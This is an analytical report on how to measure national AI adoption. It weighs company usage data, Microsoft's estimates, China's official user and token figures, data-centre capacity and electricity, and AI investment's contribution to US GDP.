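Anthropic's figures are weak evidence for either the worker survey's or Microsoft's comparison of France and the United States. Americans used Claude 1.9 times as much as the French, which fits the worker survey better than Microsoft's estimate. But the two countries could be using AI equally if Claude had 6% of the American market and 3.2% of the French one.

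### Three companies' data and countries' exposure to AI

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compared data from all three companies with an independent measure. They estimated each country's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up given the jobs people do there:

national exposure = sum over occupations of (share of employment × exposure of the occupation)

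The employment shares come from the International Labour Organization and cover 40 groups of occupations in 141 countries. The exposure scores come from a study in which workers and experts rated a sample of tasks and a model predicted the ratings for the rest. Office and professional jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, and these countries' exposure scores are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. China has no score because its employment data are not detailed enough.

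Murugan and colleagues then tested how well exposure predicts AI use. Exposure explained 77% of the variation in Claude use across 114 countries, 81% of the variation in ChatGPT rank across 88, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimated adoption rate across 106. An increase of 0.1 in exposure was associated with 12 times as much Claude use and a Microsoft adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher.

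These results are less informative than they look. Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for national income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction of use for any of the three sources. For Claude, income alone predicted use better than exposure did. Microsoft's estimate also has part of the relationship built in, because its formula, as Misra and colleagues describe it, multiplies by computer ownership.

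A shared relationship with exposure also doesn't mean that the sources agree with each other. If all three covered the same countries, these percentages would be consistent with a correlation between the Claude and Microsoft figures anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The sources clearly agree that countries with higher incomes and more office work use AI more, but they agree much less about how countries with similar incomes and amounts of office work compare.

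| Country | Exposure (Murugan and colleagues) | Claude index, August 2025 (Appel and colleagues) | AI User Share, 2025 (Misra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.37 | 4.57 | 58.6% |
| United States | 0.32 | 3.62 | 26.3% |
| France | 0.32 | 1.94 | 40.9% |
| Japan | 0.32 | 1.86 | 16.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.28 | Below 2.19 | 59.4% |

France and Japan have almost the same exposure and Claude use, but Microsoft's estimate for France is more than twice its estimate for Japan. The Claude column measures the volume of conversations, while the Microsoft column measures the number of people, so the two would differ somewhat even if both were perfectly accurate. A country with few but very active users would score higher in the Claude column.

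### What pooling would fix

If AI companies combined their records, the popularity of any one product would affect country comparisons much less. In the invented example, adding Claude and ChatGPT conversations gives 90 in the first country and 75 in the second. The threefold difference in Anthropic's data shrinks to a factor of 1.2, and the remaining difference would disappear if the other providers added their records.

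Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, so the companies would first need a common unit to combine their records. Counting people would be harder, because someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT would appear twice unless the companies matched their accounts, which would create a serious privacy problem.

Web-traffic data already cover many products. Liu and Wang's estimates for the World Bank use figures from Semrush, which tracks visits to rival AI sites in the same way. This avoids most of the single-company bias but loses the detail that makes company records useful. A visit could be one question or an afternoon's work, and website visits leave out use through phone apps and other software. Traffic estimates are therefore a good check on whether one company's ranking reflects its market share, but they don't measure well how intensively a country uses AI.

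Even pooled records would place some users in the wrong country and omit others. Both companies infer a user's country from their internet address, which is misleading when someone uses a virtual private network (VPN) to route traffic through another country. Anthropic excludes connections that its location provider identifies as VPNs or hosting services, so it undercounts places where VPNs are common. OpenAI warns that its locations may be wrong for VPN users.

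Counting users in the wrong country can inflate usage figures most for small countries with many servers. Singapore has about four million working-age people. If one in a thousand working-age people in China reached ChatGPT through a server in Singapore, that would add about a million users to Singapore's total.

Business accounts are a larger omission. OpenAI's country data cover only the plans that individuals manage, and exclude company and university accounts as well as Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's country data for 2025 likewise cover only individual plans. When a firm moves its staff from personal accounts to a company one, their AI use disappears from the national figures, even if it has increased. Excluding business accounts probably hides more use in the United States than in France, since American employees are much more likely to get AI tools from their employer.

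Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic publishes data on customers who buy this access directly, but does not break the data down by country. The data exclude businesses that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

Even a breakdown by country could be misleading here. If a lawyer in São Paulo uses a legal app that runs on a server in Virginia, the request reaches Anthropic from Virginia.

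## China: official user counts, token totals and targets

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in mainland China, so their records contain almost nothing about the world's second-largest economy. Chinese authorities publish three figures: a count of generative AI users, a daily total of the tokens that models process, and a target for how widely AI should spread by 2027. The user count can be compared with foreign estimates after some adjustment, but the token total and the target have no real counterpart in American or European statistics.

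### The count of users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that manages the .cn domain and reports regularly on internet use, counts China's generative AI users. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives its latest count, for the end of June 2026. The earlier counts come from Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

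| Date | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

More than half of the growth came in the first half of 2025, just after DeepSeek released its model.

CNNIC's percentage is based on China's whole population, including babies. Dividing 602 million by 42.8% gives about 1.41 billion people. The December figure would be 53.5% as a share of the country's 1.125 billion internet users.

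Other parts of the definition are less clear. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes the newest count as an estimate, and neither that article nor Xinhua's English one explains how recently someone must have used AI to count as a user. The June 2026 figure comes from a special report on generative AI and the December one from CNNIC's general report on the internet, so their methods may differ slightly. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76% of users ask generative AI for answers, 48% use it to process images or video, and 38% use it to process text, but these percentages don't show how often they do so.

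### Why Microsoft's estimate is so much lower

Microsoft estimated that about 16% of people aged 15 to 64 in China used AI in the second half of 2025, while CNNIC reported 42.8% of the whole population that December. Comparing the same age group would, if anything, widen the gap. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64. If people outside that age group were just as likely to use AI, CNNIC's rate for the group would still be 42.8%. If none of them used it, all 602 million users CNNIC counted would be in the group, and the rate would be 62%. CNNIC's rate for the group is probably somewhere between the two, about three or four times Microsoft's.

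Some of this gap is to be expected, because in the United States the survey reported by Harvard University's tracker also gives a rate about 1.8 times Microsoft's. Applying that ratio to China would raise Microsoft's 16% to about 29%. The remaining 14 to 33 percentage points need an explanation specific to China.

Sparse telemetry could explain much of the gap. Microsoft blends a country's rate with the global average when few people there share their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Chinese Windows users visit AI sites, the global average is 20%, and China's opt-in rate is a tenth of the world's. The blended rate would be 24%, so this step alone would remove more than half of the use from the estimate. Microsoft's final figure for China is close to its world average, which is consistent with heavy blending, but the later adjustments for computers and phones could also explain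 this.

Microsoft's estimate for China also depends on which 19 products it tracks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are on the list, but their makers do not offer them in mainland China, so almost all the Chinese use that Microsoft detects must come from DeepSeek and any other tracked products available there. Anyone who uses only Chinese apps missing from the list counts as a non-user.

Microsoft's scaling for phone use works badly where people use AI mainly in phone apps, which web traffic does not capture. If 10% of people used AI on a desktop, a mobile factor of 1 would give a total of 19%, and a factor of 3 would give 37%. Microsoft replaces unusually high factors, so it might replace the factor of 3 even if it were accurate.

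The definition of a user could also explain some of the gap. Xinhua's account of CNNIC's 2025 report mentions AI in search, office assistance and smart devices. If CNNIC counts people who use AI only in these forms, it includes many whom Microsoft leaves out. Reliably estimating the size of any of these effects would require China's opt-in rate and CNNIC's questions. But Microsoft's method can miss users in more ways in China than almost anywhere else, so CNNIC's count is probably more accurate.

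The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) concludes that the United States still leads China in AI use, by 54.6% to 42.8%. The American figure appears to be the Real-Time Population Survey's rate for adults aged 18 to 64 in August 2025, while the Chinese figure includes children and pensioners. China's rate for a similar age range could be from about 43% to 62%, so it is unclear from these two figures which country is ahead.

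### The daily token totals

The National Data Administration, the agency responsible for developing China's data economy, measures AI use by token volume. Its head, Liu Liehong, announced the first three totals below in March 2026, according to 网易's *Token中文名定了* (2026). Two incompatible figures for average daily use as of June followed. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put it at more than 175 trillion tokens, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). The Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报, gave a figure of more than 500 trillion without citing a source in *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026).

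| Period | Tokens per day | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | CCID |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | State media |

CCID's figure of 175 trillion implies growth of about 25% in three months, while state television's 500 trillion implies about 260%. The total had grown by 40% in the previous quarter, so CCID's figure fits the earlier series better. A sudden spread of agents or a wider definition might explain the higher figure. CCID published its figure on 31 October, but 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still repeated state television's figure on 17 November. The March total is still the newest one attributed to a named official.

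None of these announcements explains which companies report their tokens, whether the total covers foreign customers of Chinese models, or whether a call counts twice if both the cloud provider and the model's maker report it. Companies also run models on their own servers, and the agency may have no way of seeing that use.

The administration also has an interest in the result. Yang's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, attributes to it a plan to build industry datasets as "fuel" for AI. In November, Liu promised to expand the use of token services and improve the standards for metering and billing them, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Better standards would help, but they would create a series break unless the agency recalculated its older totals.

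### What tokens measure

TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) correctly describes the token total as a measure of processing, not of users. This is the total's main advantage, because a count of users doesn't show how heavily each person uses AI.

But software must be generating and rereading most of these tokens, rather than people writing and reading them. Even CCID's lower total comes to about 250,000 tokens a day for each of CNNIC's 700 million users, roughly the length of two novels.

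Agents are the likeliest reason. As TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion, up more than 1,000-fold* (2026) notes, one instruction to an agent can set off several calls to a model. With each call, the agent typically sends the model everything it has read and done so far. If the first call contains *c* tokens and each later call adds *d* more, the tokens sent over *n* calls are:

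total input = *n* × *c* + *d* × *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

If the first call uses 2,000 tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, 20 calls use 230,000 tokens and 40 calls use 860,000. Doubling the number of calls therefore nearly quadruples the total. Providers often store the repeated text to avoid processing it again, so a total that includes stored text can be several times larger than one that excludes it. This could explain why the two June figures differ, though no one has confirmed it.

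Token use can grow much faster than the amount of work done. For example, a hypothetical company starts with only chatbots, which use 2,000 tokens per task. A year later it also has agents, which use 42,000.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tasks per day | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Agent tasks per day | 0 | 400 |
| All completed tasks | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per day | 2 million | 20 million |

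The company's token use rises tenfold while its completed tasks only double, with agents doing a fifth of the tasks and using 84% of the tokens. The company may still have gained more than the doubling suggests, if the agents' tasks are harder ones that would have taken its staff days. The token total doesn't show whether they are, because an agent stuck in a loop also uses tokens. In their study of the token economy, *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*, 欧阳 and 黄 (2026) likewise argue that the value users get from each token differs markedly between applications.

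Reasoning models raise the count in a similar way, by generating long intermediate text before a short answer. The count also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model splits a Chinese document into 600 tokens and another splits it into 1,000, switching to the second raises measured use by two-thirds for the same document. AI companies may also run their own models to test new versions or write training data. If the national total includes this use, part of its growth comes from the AI industry itself.

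Falling prices also make token totals harder to interpret. 欧阳 and 黄 describe a loop in which cheaper tokens increase demand, which spreads fixed costs over more use and allows further price cuts. If the price falls by 90% while volume rises tenfold, customers spend the same amount as before.

A popular international comparison counts tokens by where a model's maker is based, not where its users are. 东方财富网's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 165.9 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, against 13.9 trillion for American ones. A programmer in Texas who uses a Chinese model adds to the Chinese total. The figures cover ranked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, so they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or a Chinese app directly. The ranking is decent evidence that Chinese models sell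 well on OpenRouter, but it doesn't measure how much people in China use AI.

### The 70% target

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the plan's six areas, which range from science and industry to public services and global cooperation. The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027.

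The Australian research centre USSC says there is no guidance on how to measure this rate. The numerator combines devices with software, and the denominator could be people, households, firms or devices sold. If the denominator were phones sold, the rate would measure access, and China could reach 70% as people replaced their old phones, even if hardly anyone used the AI features. If the rate were the share of firms using agents in their work, 70% would be far higher than any national rate in official European or US surveys.

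Local governments have adopted the same measure. Chongqing's municipal government aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national plan, and 80% in 2027. Cities could reach their goals by choosing convenient definitions, which could differ from one city to another. CNNIC's 50% counts people who use generative AI, not terminals or agents, so it doesn't measure progress toward these targets.

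### Figures for Chinese firms

The Eurostat survey, the BTOS and the matched worker survey all leave out China. The closest official figure covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). The industry ministry's chief engineer said at a briefing that more than 30% of them apply AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). About 12% of American manufacturers used AI in late 2025, but that rate includes the smallest employers and has a two-week reference period. Xinhua's report doesn't give a reference period for the Chinese figure or define "apply".

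Estimates of AI use in Chinese industry depend on how use is defined. According to China Innovation Watch, China's planning agency cited data from the research firm IDC showing that AI use in industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year. The ministry later gave a much lower figure, just over 30%. The two figures must be measuring different things, and a fivefold rise in one year suggests that the sample or the question may have changed.

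Officials also count projects such as smart factories. IT之家 reports that China has more than 500 "excellence-level" smart factories, the second-highest of four official grades, and that they cover over 80% of the main categories of manufacturing. A category needs only one such factory to be covered, so the typical plant could still use very little AI.

### Whether China spreads AI faster

Those who expect China to spread AI unusually fast can point to CNNIC's user count, which nearly tripled in 18 months, and to cheap domestic models. They can also cite USSC, which notes that Beijing can set long-term policy without the interruption of elections, and that an earlier industrial plan expanded China's manufacturing and its market share despite mixed results in aviation and chips.

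Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued the opposite in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023). He wrote that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so observers who look at research output overestimate its strength. His evidence predates the boom in generative AI, and a chatbot on a phone spreads far more easily than industrial software. But some of the obstacles he had in mind remain. In the 人民日报 article, CCID's deputy head, Zhu Min, says that combining AI with software still lacks a secure foundation of affordable computing power, good data and common standards.

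The two views are partly about different groups of users. CNNIC's count is good evidence that Chinese consumers have taken up AI quickly, even if it is too high by a quarter. Ding's argument is mainly about businesses. The business figures, the ministry's 30% and IDC's 47.5%, are too poorly defined to show whether Chinese factories are ahead of German ones.

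## Computing power and data centres as stand-ins for AI use

China's token totals are flawed, but they count work that AI models have done. American and European statistics have no such total, so analysts often use compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, as a stand-in. Most compute sits in data centres, which are much easier to observe than their users. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, need permits and a grid connection, and are visible in satellite images.

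According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds large AI sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then estimates each site's capacity from the images, permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

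Satellites can't show what the servers in a data centre are doing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, major AI providers reported about three times as many active users over the past year and five times as much revenue. An estimate based on electricity use would have missed most of the growth in users.

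### From planned spending to economic value

Planned spending leads to economic value through a chain of steps, and a figure for one step is a poor predictor of the next. The money has to buy chips, the chips need electricity and have to run models, the models have to complete tasks, and the tasks have to be worth something to someone.

The largest American technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. Early in 2026, leading data-centre companies planned to spend $715 billion that year, 75% more than in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The plans have since grown. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts planned spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or as much as $740 billion for these four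 alone. These are company-wide totals, so Amazon's includes warehouses as well as servers. GDP counts the spending as investment even if nobody uses the chips.

Many planned data centres will never open. In Texas, large electricity users, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 GW, far above the state's record demand of 85 GW. The IEA warns that project pipelines are not a reliable guide to future demand, and it discounts them heavily in its own projections. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, but the IEA's central projection is that the region's total will grow only from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030.

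Projects also change hands. Microsoft took over sites in Texas and Norway that were first linked to OpenAI, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* (2026). Adding up both companies' announcements would count those sites twice.

Even the money companies do spend may buy less capacity than it seems to. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW if it all went into such sites. But the price of memory chips rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. If memory had made up 5% of a data centre's cost (an invented share), that increase alone would raise the cost of the same capacity by 45%.

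Chips can also sit unused for lack of electricity. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft is short of space with electricity for its chips, while its customers want more computing than it can supply. Spending can also come well before the computing capacity it funds. According to BTW Media, about two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending in one recent quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Much of the rest presumably went on buildings, some of which will not hold working chips for a year or more.

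### Capacity, electricity and completed tasks

Capacity is the most power a data centre's equipment can draw, and the average draw is much lower. The world's data centres had 114 GW of capacity in 2025. At full power all year, they would have used about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, but the IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh, or 48% of the maximum. The large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60–80% of their capacity.

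Electricity use is a better guide to activity than capacity, but servers also draw power when they have nothing to do. The IEA models a server's power draw as:

power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

Suppose a server draws 200 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at full load. At 50% utilisation it draws 600 watts, and at 25% it draws 400, so halving its useful work cuts its electricity use by only a third.

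The same amount of electricity also supports different amounts of computing, depending on the chips. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which supplies Anthropic, has the most power of any in Epoch AI's database. Its computers draw 1,037 megawatts (MW) and do the work of about 818,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, draws less power, at 946 MW, but does the work of 1.1 million H100s.

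Much of this computing doesn't serve users. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies also use their capacity for research experiments and for training new models. A company that doubled its training runs would need more chips and electricity even if it gained no users. The IEA believes that running finished models now takes clearly more energy than training them. But it notes that the companies that have published their energy use per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, chatbots, video and agents.

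Growth in electricity use can understate growth in the number of tasks AI completes, because models are becoming more efficient. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency each year. If efficiency triples and electricity use grows by half, models can complete four and a half times as many tasks of the same kind.

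The kind of task matters even more. The IEA calculated how much electricity 10 billion chatbot queries a day would use, which is about four times the number ChatGPT received in mid-2025. At a generous one watt-hour per query, the total is only about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. The number of people chatting with AI could therefore double without noticeably changing how much electricity the world's data centres use. Agents, video generation and long reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer, so a small number of heavy users can use more electricity than a very large number of light ones.

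None of these measures shows what a completed task was worth. Generating a video that its maker then deletes may use far more electricity than drafting the contract that wins a firm its biggest customer.

### How much of it is AI

Data centres also host websites, store photographs, stream films and run company databases. To use data centres' electricity consumption as evidence about AI, researchers must first subtract the electricity used for these other tasks, which they can estimate only roughly from the available figures.

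The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. They must therefore have used less than about 155 TWh in 2025, under a third of all data-centre electricity use. On the same figures, they probably accounted for most of that year's growth, up to 52 of the 69 TWh added.

In April 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly half of it at AI-focused sites. In its November outlook, the IEA raised the total to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

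The IEA calls data centres "AI-focused" if they have large numbers of servers containing accelerators, which are specialised chips for training and running AI models. Because this category is based on equipment rather than the work being done, it leaves out the small AI models that ordinary data centres can also run.

Epoch AI also defines its sites by their equipment. It counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they run AI hardware and share an operator or hardware owner. In late November 2026 its database covered 96 such centres, with 15.1 GW of capacity for computers and 19.6 GW in total, including cooling and other equipment. Running at 60–80% of total capacity, they would use 103–137 TWh a year. The database covers only sites that Epoch AI has found and studied, so these figures are not a world total.

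Company accounts are of limited help in measuring AI use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) note that the big cloud companies do not report AI revenue separately from revenue for conventional services, which probably still bring in more.

### Do the United States and China hold 86% of capacity?

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* announcement states that the United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. This figure is almost certainly a mistake.

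The underlying report cites IEA estimates of 53.7 GW for the United States and 31.9 GW for China, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). These add up to 85.6 GW. For the two countries to have 86% of the world's capacity, the world total would have to be almost exactly 100 GW, leaving about 14 GW for all other countries. But the IEA puts Europe alone at 17 GW. Most likely, someone added up the gigawatts and read the sum as a percentage.

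The IEA's more recent figures for 2025 are 52 GW for the United States and 28 GW for China, which together make 70% of the world's 114 GW. Axios (2026) reports a still lower combined share of 63% from the research firm Rystad Energy, with the United States at 42% of installed capacity and mainland China at half that.

Microsoft's figure of 86% might be closer to the truth for AI alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If China had about 12%, the two countries together would reach 86%. But that match would be a coincidence, since Microsoft's inputs cover data centres of every kind.

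### Hosting and using

Even if Microsoft had calculated the share correctly, it would show where the servers are, not where their users live. The same is true of any measure of capacity per country, because a data centre can serve customers on another continent, and it often makes sense to build one where land and electricity are cheap or tax breaks are generous.

The table compares the IEA's capacity figures for 2025 with Microsoft's estimates of AI use from the same year. The IEA gives no separate figure for the United Arab Emirates, so the table uses the figure for the whole Middle East as an upper limit.

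| Place | Data-centre capacity (IEA) | Capacity per inhabitant | AI User Share (Misra and colleagues; Campus Technology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 GW | About 150 watts | 26.3% |
| China | 28 GW | About 20 watts | 15.4% |
| Europe | 17 GW | About 25 watts | France 40.9%, Norway 45.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | At most 0.4 GW | At most 40 watts | 59.4% |

Even if every data centre in the Middle East were in the United Arab Emirates, the country would have only about a quarter as much capacity per inhabitant as the United States. Yet Microsoft estimates that its rate of AI use is more than twice as high. Microsoft's estimates have serious problems, particularly for the United States and China, but there is a mismatch in other data too. Americans were also ahead of Europeans in the matched worker survey, but by much less than the roughly sixfold difference in data-centre capacity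 per inhabitant. Using capacity as a stand-in for AI use would therefore correctly place Americans ahead but greatly exaggerate the gap.

The two largest hosts also differ in whom they serve. American cloud companies sell to customers worldwide, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the global cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Some of the 52 GW in the United States must therefore serve people elsewhere, while some of the American companies' capacity is abroad. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of either there is.

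Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has only recently invited applications for another 200 MW. Meanwhile, developers have built just across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, where Epoch AI lists a 473 MW site, the fifth-largest in its database. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* treats Singapore and southern Malaysia as one regional hub, but a table of capacity by country counts the Johor site as Malaysian, even if many of its customers are in Singapore or further away.

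Microsoft draws a different lesson from the countries with the highest adoption. In its announcement, it presents the Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as proof that AI can spread quickly even in countries without their own data centres or leading AI models. This is plausible for the Emirates. But Singapore is part of a regional hub, and Dublin is one of Europe's five main data-centre clusters, along with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris. Because Ireland hosts many data centres as well as using AI heavily, its high adoption can't show that data centres are unnecessary. The Emirates' high adoption doesn't show that they are useless either.

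The way capacity is estimated is another reason not to read much into such comparisons. Nobody publishes a complete list of data centres by country, so the IEA estimates the world's stock of servers from shipments and divides it among regions. It starts with a market-research firm's regional breakdown, then adds detail using data-centre revenues, project databases and a World Bank index of how digital each economy was in 2016. The IEA therefore assumes that more digital economies have more servers, and a correlation between capacity and AI adoption would partly reflect that assumption.

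### What compute can show

Computing capacity sets a ceiling on AI use, at least for AI that runs in data centres and not on phones or laptops. The ceiling is more informative for some tasks than others. AI-focused sites used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. At one watt-hour per query, that would have been enough for about 425 billion queries a day, or 50 for every person on Earth. People clearly ask fewer than that, so the ceiling does little to help estimate how many queries they make.

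The ceiling is more useful for agents. If an agent's task takes 100 watt-hours (an invented figure, but within the range of the IEA's comparison), the same electricity is enough for about 4 billion tasks a day, or one for every two people. A forecast that every office worker will have dozens of agents running all day could come true only with far more data centres or far more efficient models. The supply of high-end memory also limits how fast the ceiling can rise. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

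Spending plans are useful evidence of what companies expect, because the companies are risking their own money, but those expectations may be wrong. Investors have become more cautious since late 2025, and rivals building for the same future customers can easily build too much in total. Microsoft's report that demand exceeds supply is evidence against widespread idle capacity so far. It isn't direct evidence that more people are using AI, because the customers who want more computing power include AI companies training their next models.

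Capacity data are most useful for showing who controls the supply of computing power. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than the site at New Carlisle. French or Norwegian firms can normally use AI as much as they like, but if American suppliers raised prices or a government restricted exports, Europe could replace little of that computing power at home. Adoption rates do not measure this dependence. To show who controls the supply, a table of capacity should list each site's owner as well as its location, since an American company may control a data centre in Norway.

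Measuring a country's AI use from compute would require three more facts about each data centre: how busy its chips are, how much of their work serves users, and where those users are. With these, the calculation is simple:

computing used by a country = sum over all sites, at home and abroad, of (capacity × utilisation × share serving users × share of those users' computing that goes to the country)

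Suppose one country hosts 1,000 MW of AI capacity. Its chips run at 70% utilisation, half of their work serves users, and residents account for a fifth of that half, so the country uses 70 MW. A second country hosts only 100 MW, at 80% utilisation. All of that work serves users, and three-quarters of it is for residents, so they use 60 MW of domestic capacity. If they also use 40 MW of the first country's capacity, the second country uses 100 MW, over 40% more than the first, although it hosts only a tenth as much.

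Data-centre operators could supply the first fact from their own monitoring systems, and AI companies could supply the second. The location of users is harder to determine, because a bill may go to a company's head office in one country when its staff are in twenty others. Revenue by country is not a reliable substitute because, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, transfer pricing (the prices that subsidiaries of the same company charge one another) may affect where cloud companies report their sales. AI companies would have to count requests by the user's country, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for part of their business, and add up the computing that each request used.

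## AI investment in US economic growth

Data-centre spending is a poor guide to how much people use AI, but it counts directly towards gross domestic product (GDP). A building boom could therefore lift growth even in an economy where AI had hardly spread. Commentators often cite this spending as proof that AI is already making the American economy grow, but that argument can confuse the effect of building AI infrastructure with the effect of firms and workers using AI to produce more.

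Economists can check the claim about building against the national accounts. Their estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from 92% to "basically zero", but they disagree much less than this range suggests.

### What an imported server adds to GDP

The accounts calculate a country's output by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

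Suppose American companies buy $100 billion of servers in a year, $60 billion of them from abroad. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion, so the servers add $40 billion to GDP. The formula subtracts imports because investment includes everything the companies bought, wherever it was made, not because imports shrink the economy.

Growth depends on how much spending changes. If the companies buy another $100 billion of servers the next year on the same terms, GDP again includes $40 billion from servers, but they contribute nothing to growth. The contribution of any type of spending is roughly:

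growth contribution = share of GDP × growth rate

This is why a small category can grow very fast and have only a modest effect. According to the first official estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and software investment grew at 9.6%. (An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.) Carpinelli and colleagues put this kind of investment at about 4% of GDP in 2025, with roughly three times as much spent on software as on hardware. On those proportions, computers added just under 0.4 percentage points to growth and software about 0.3, which together make up 0.7 points of the 3.4% total, before subtracting any imports.

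### Finding AI in the accounts

The US national accounts have no separate category for AI. A server counts as a computer whether it runs a language model or payroll software, so researchers estimate AI investment by adding up broader categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, combines software, data-centre construction, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment.

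All but one of these categories include a good deal that has nothing to do with AI, such as office laptops and electrical works for ordinary factories. Soto and colleagues exclude communications equipment, which covers the networks inside data centres but also broadcast transmitters. Some analysts use a wider category, information processing equipment. Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, that this category includes medical instruments and photocopiers.

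One way to remove ordinary spending is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count only spending above it as AI investment. Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable over time, because other changes also push spending away from its old trend. Company accounts are no substitute, because servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and the big technology companies also build abroad, which adds little to American GDP.

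Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that the categories may also miss some AI spending, because statisticians may record some AI servers as inputs that firms use up in production rather than as investment.

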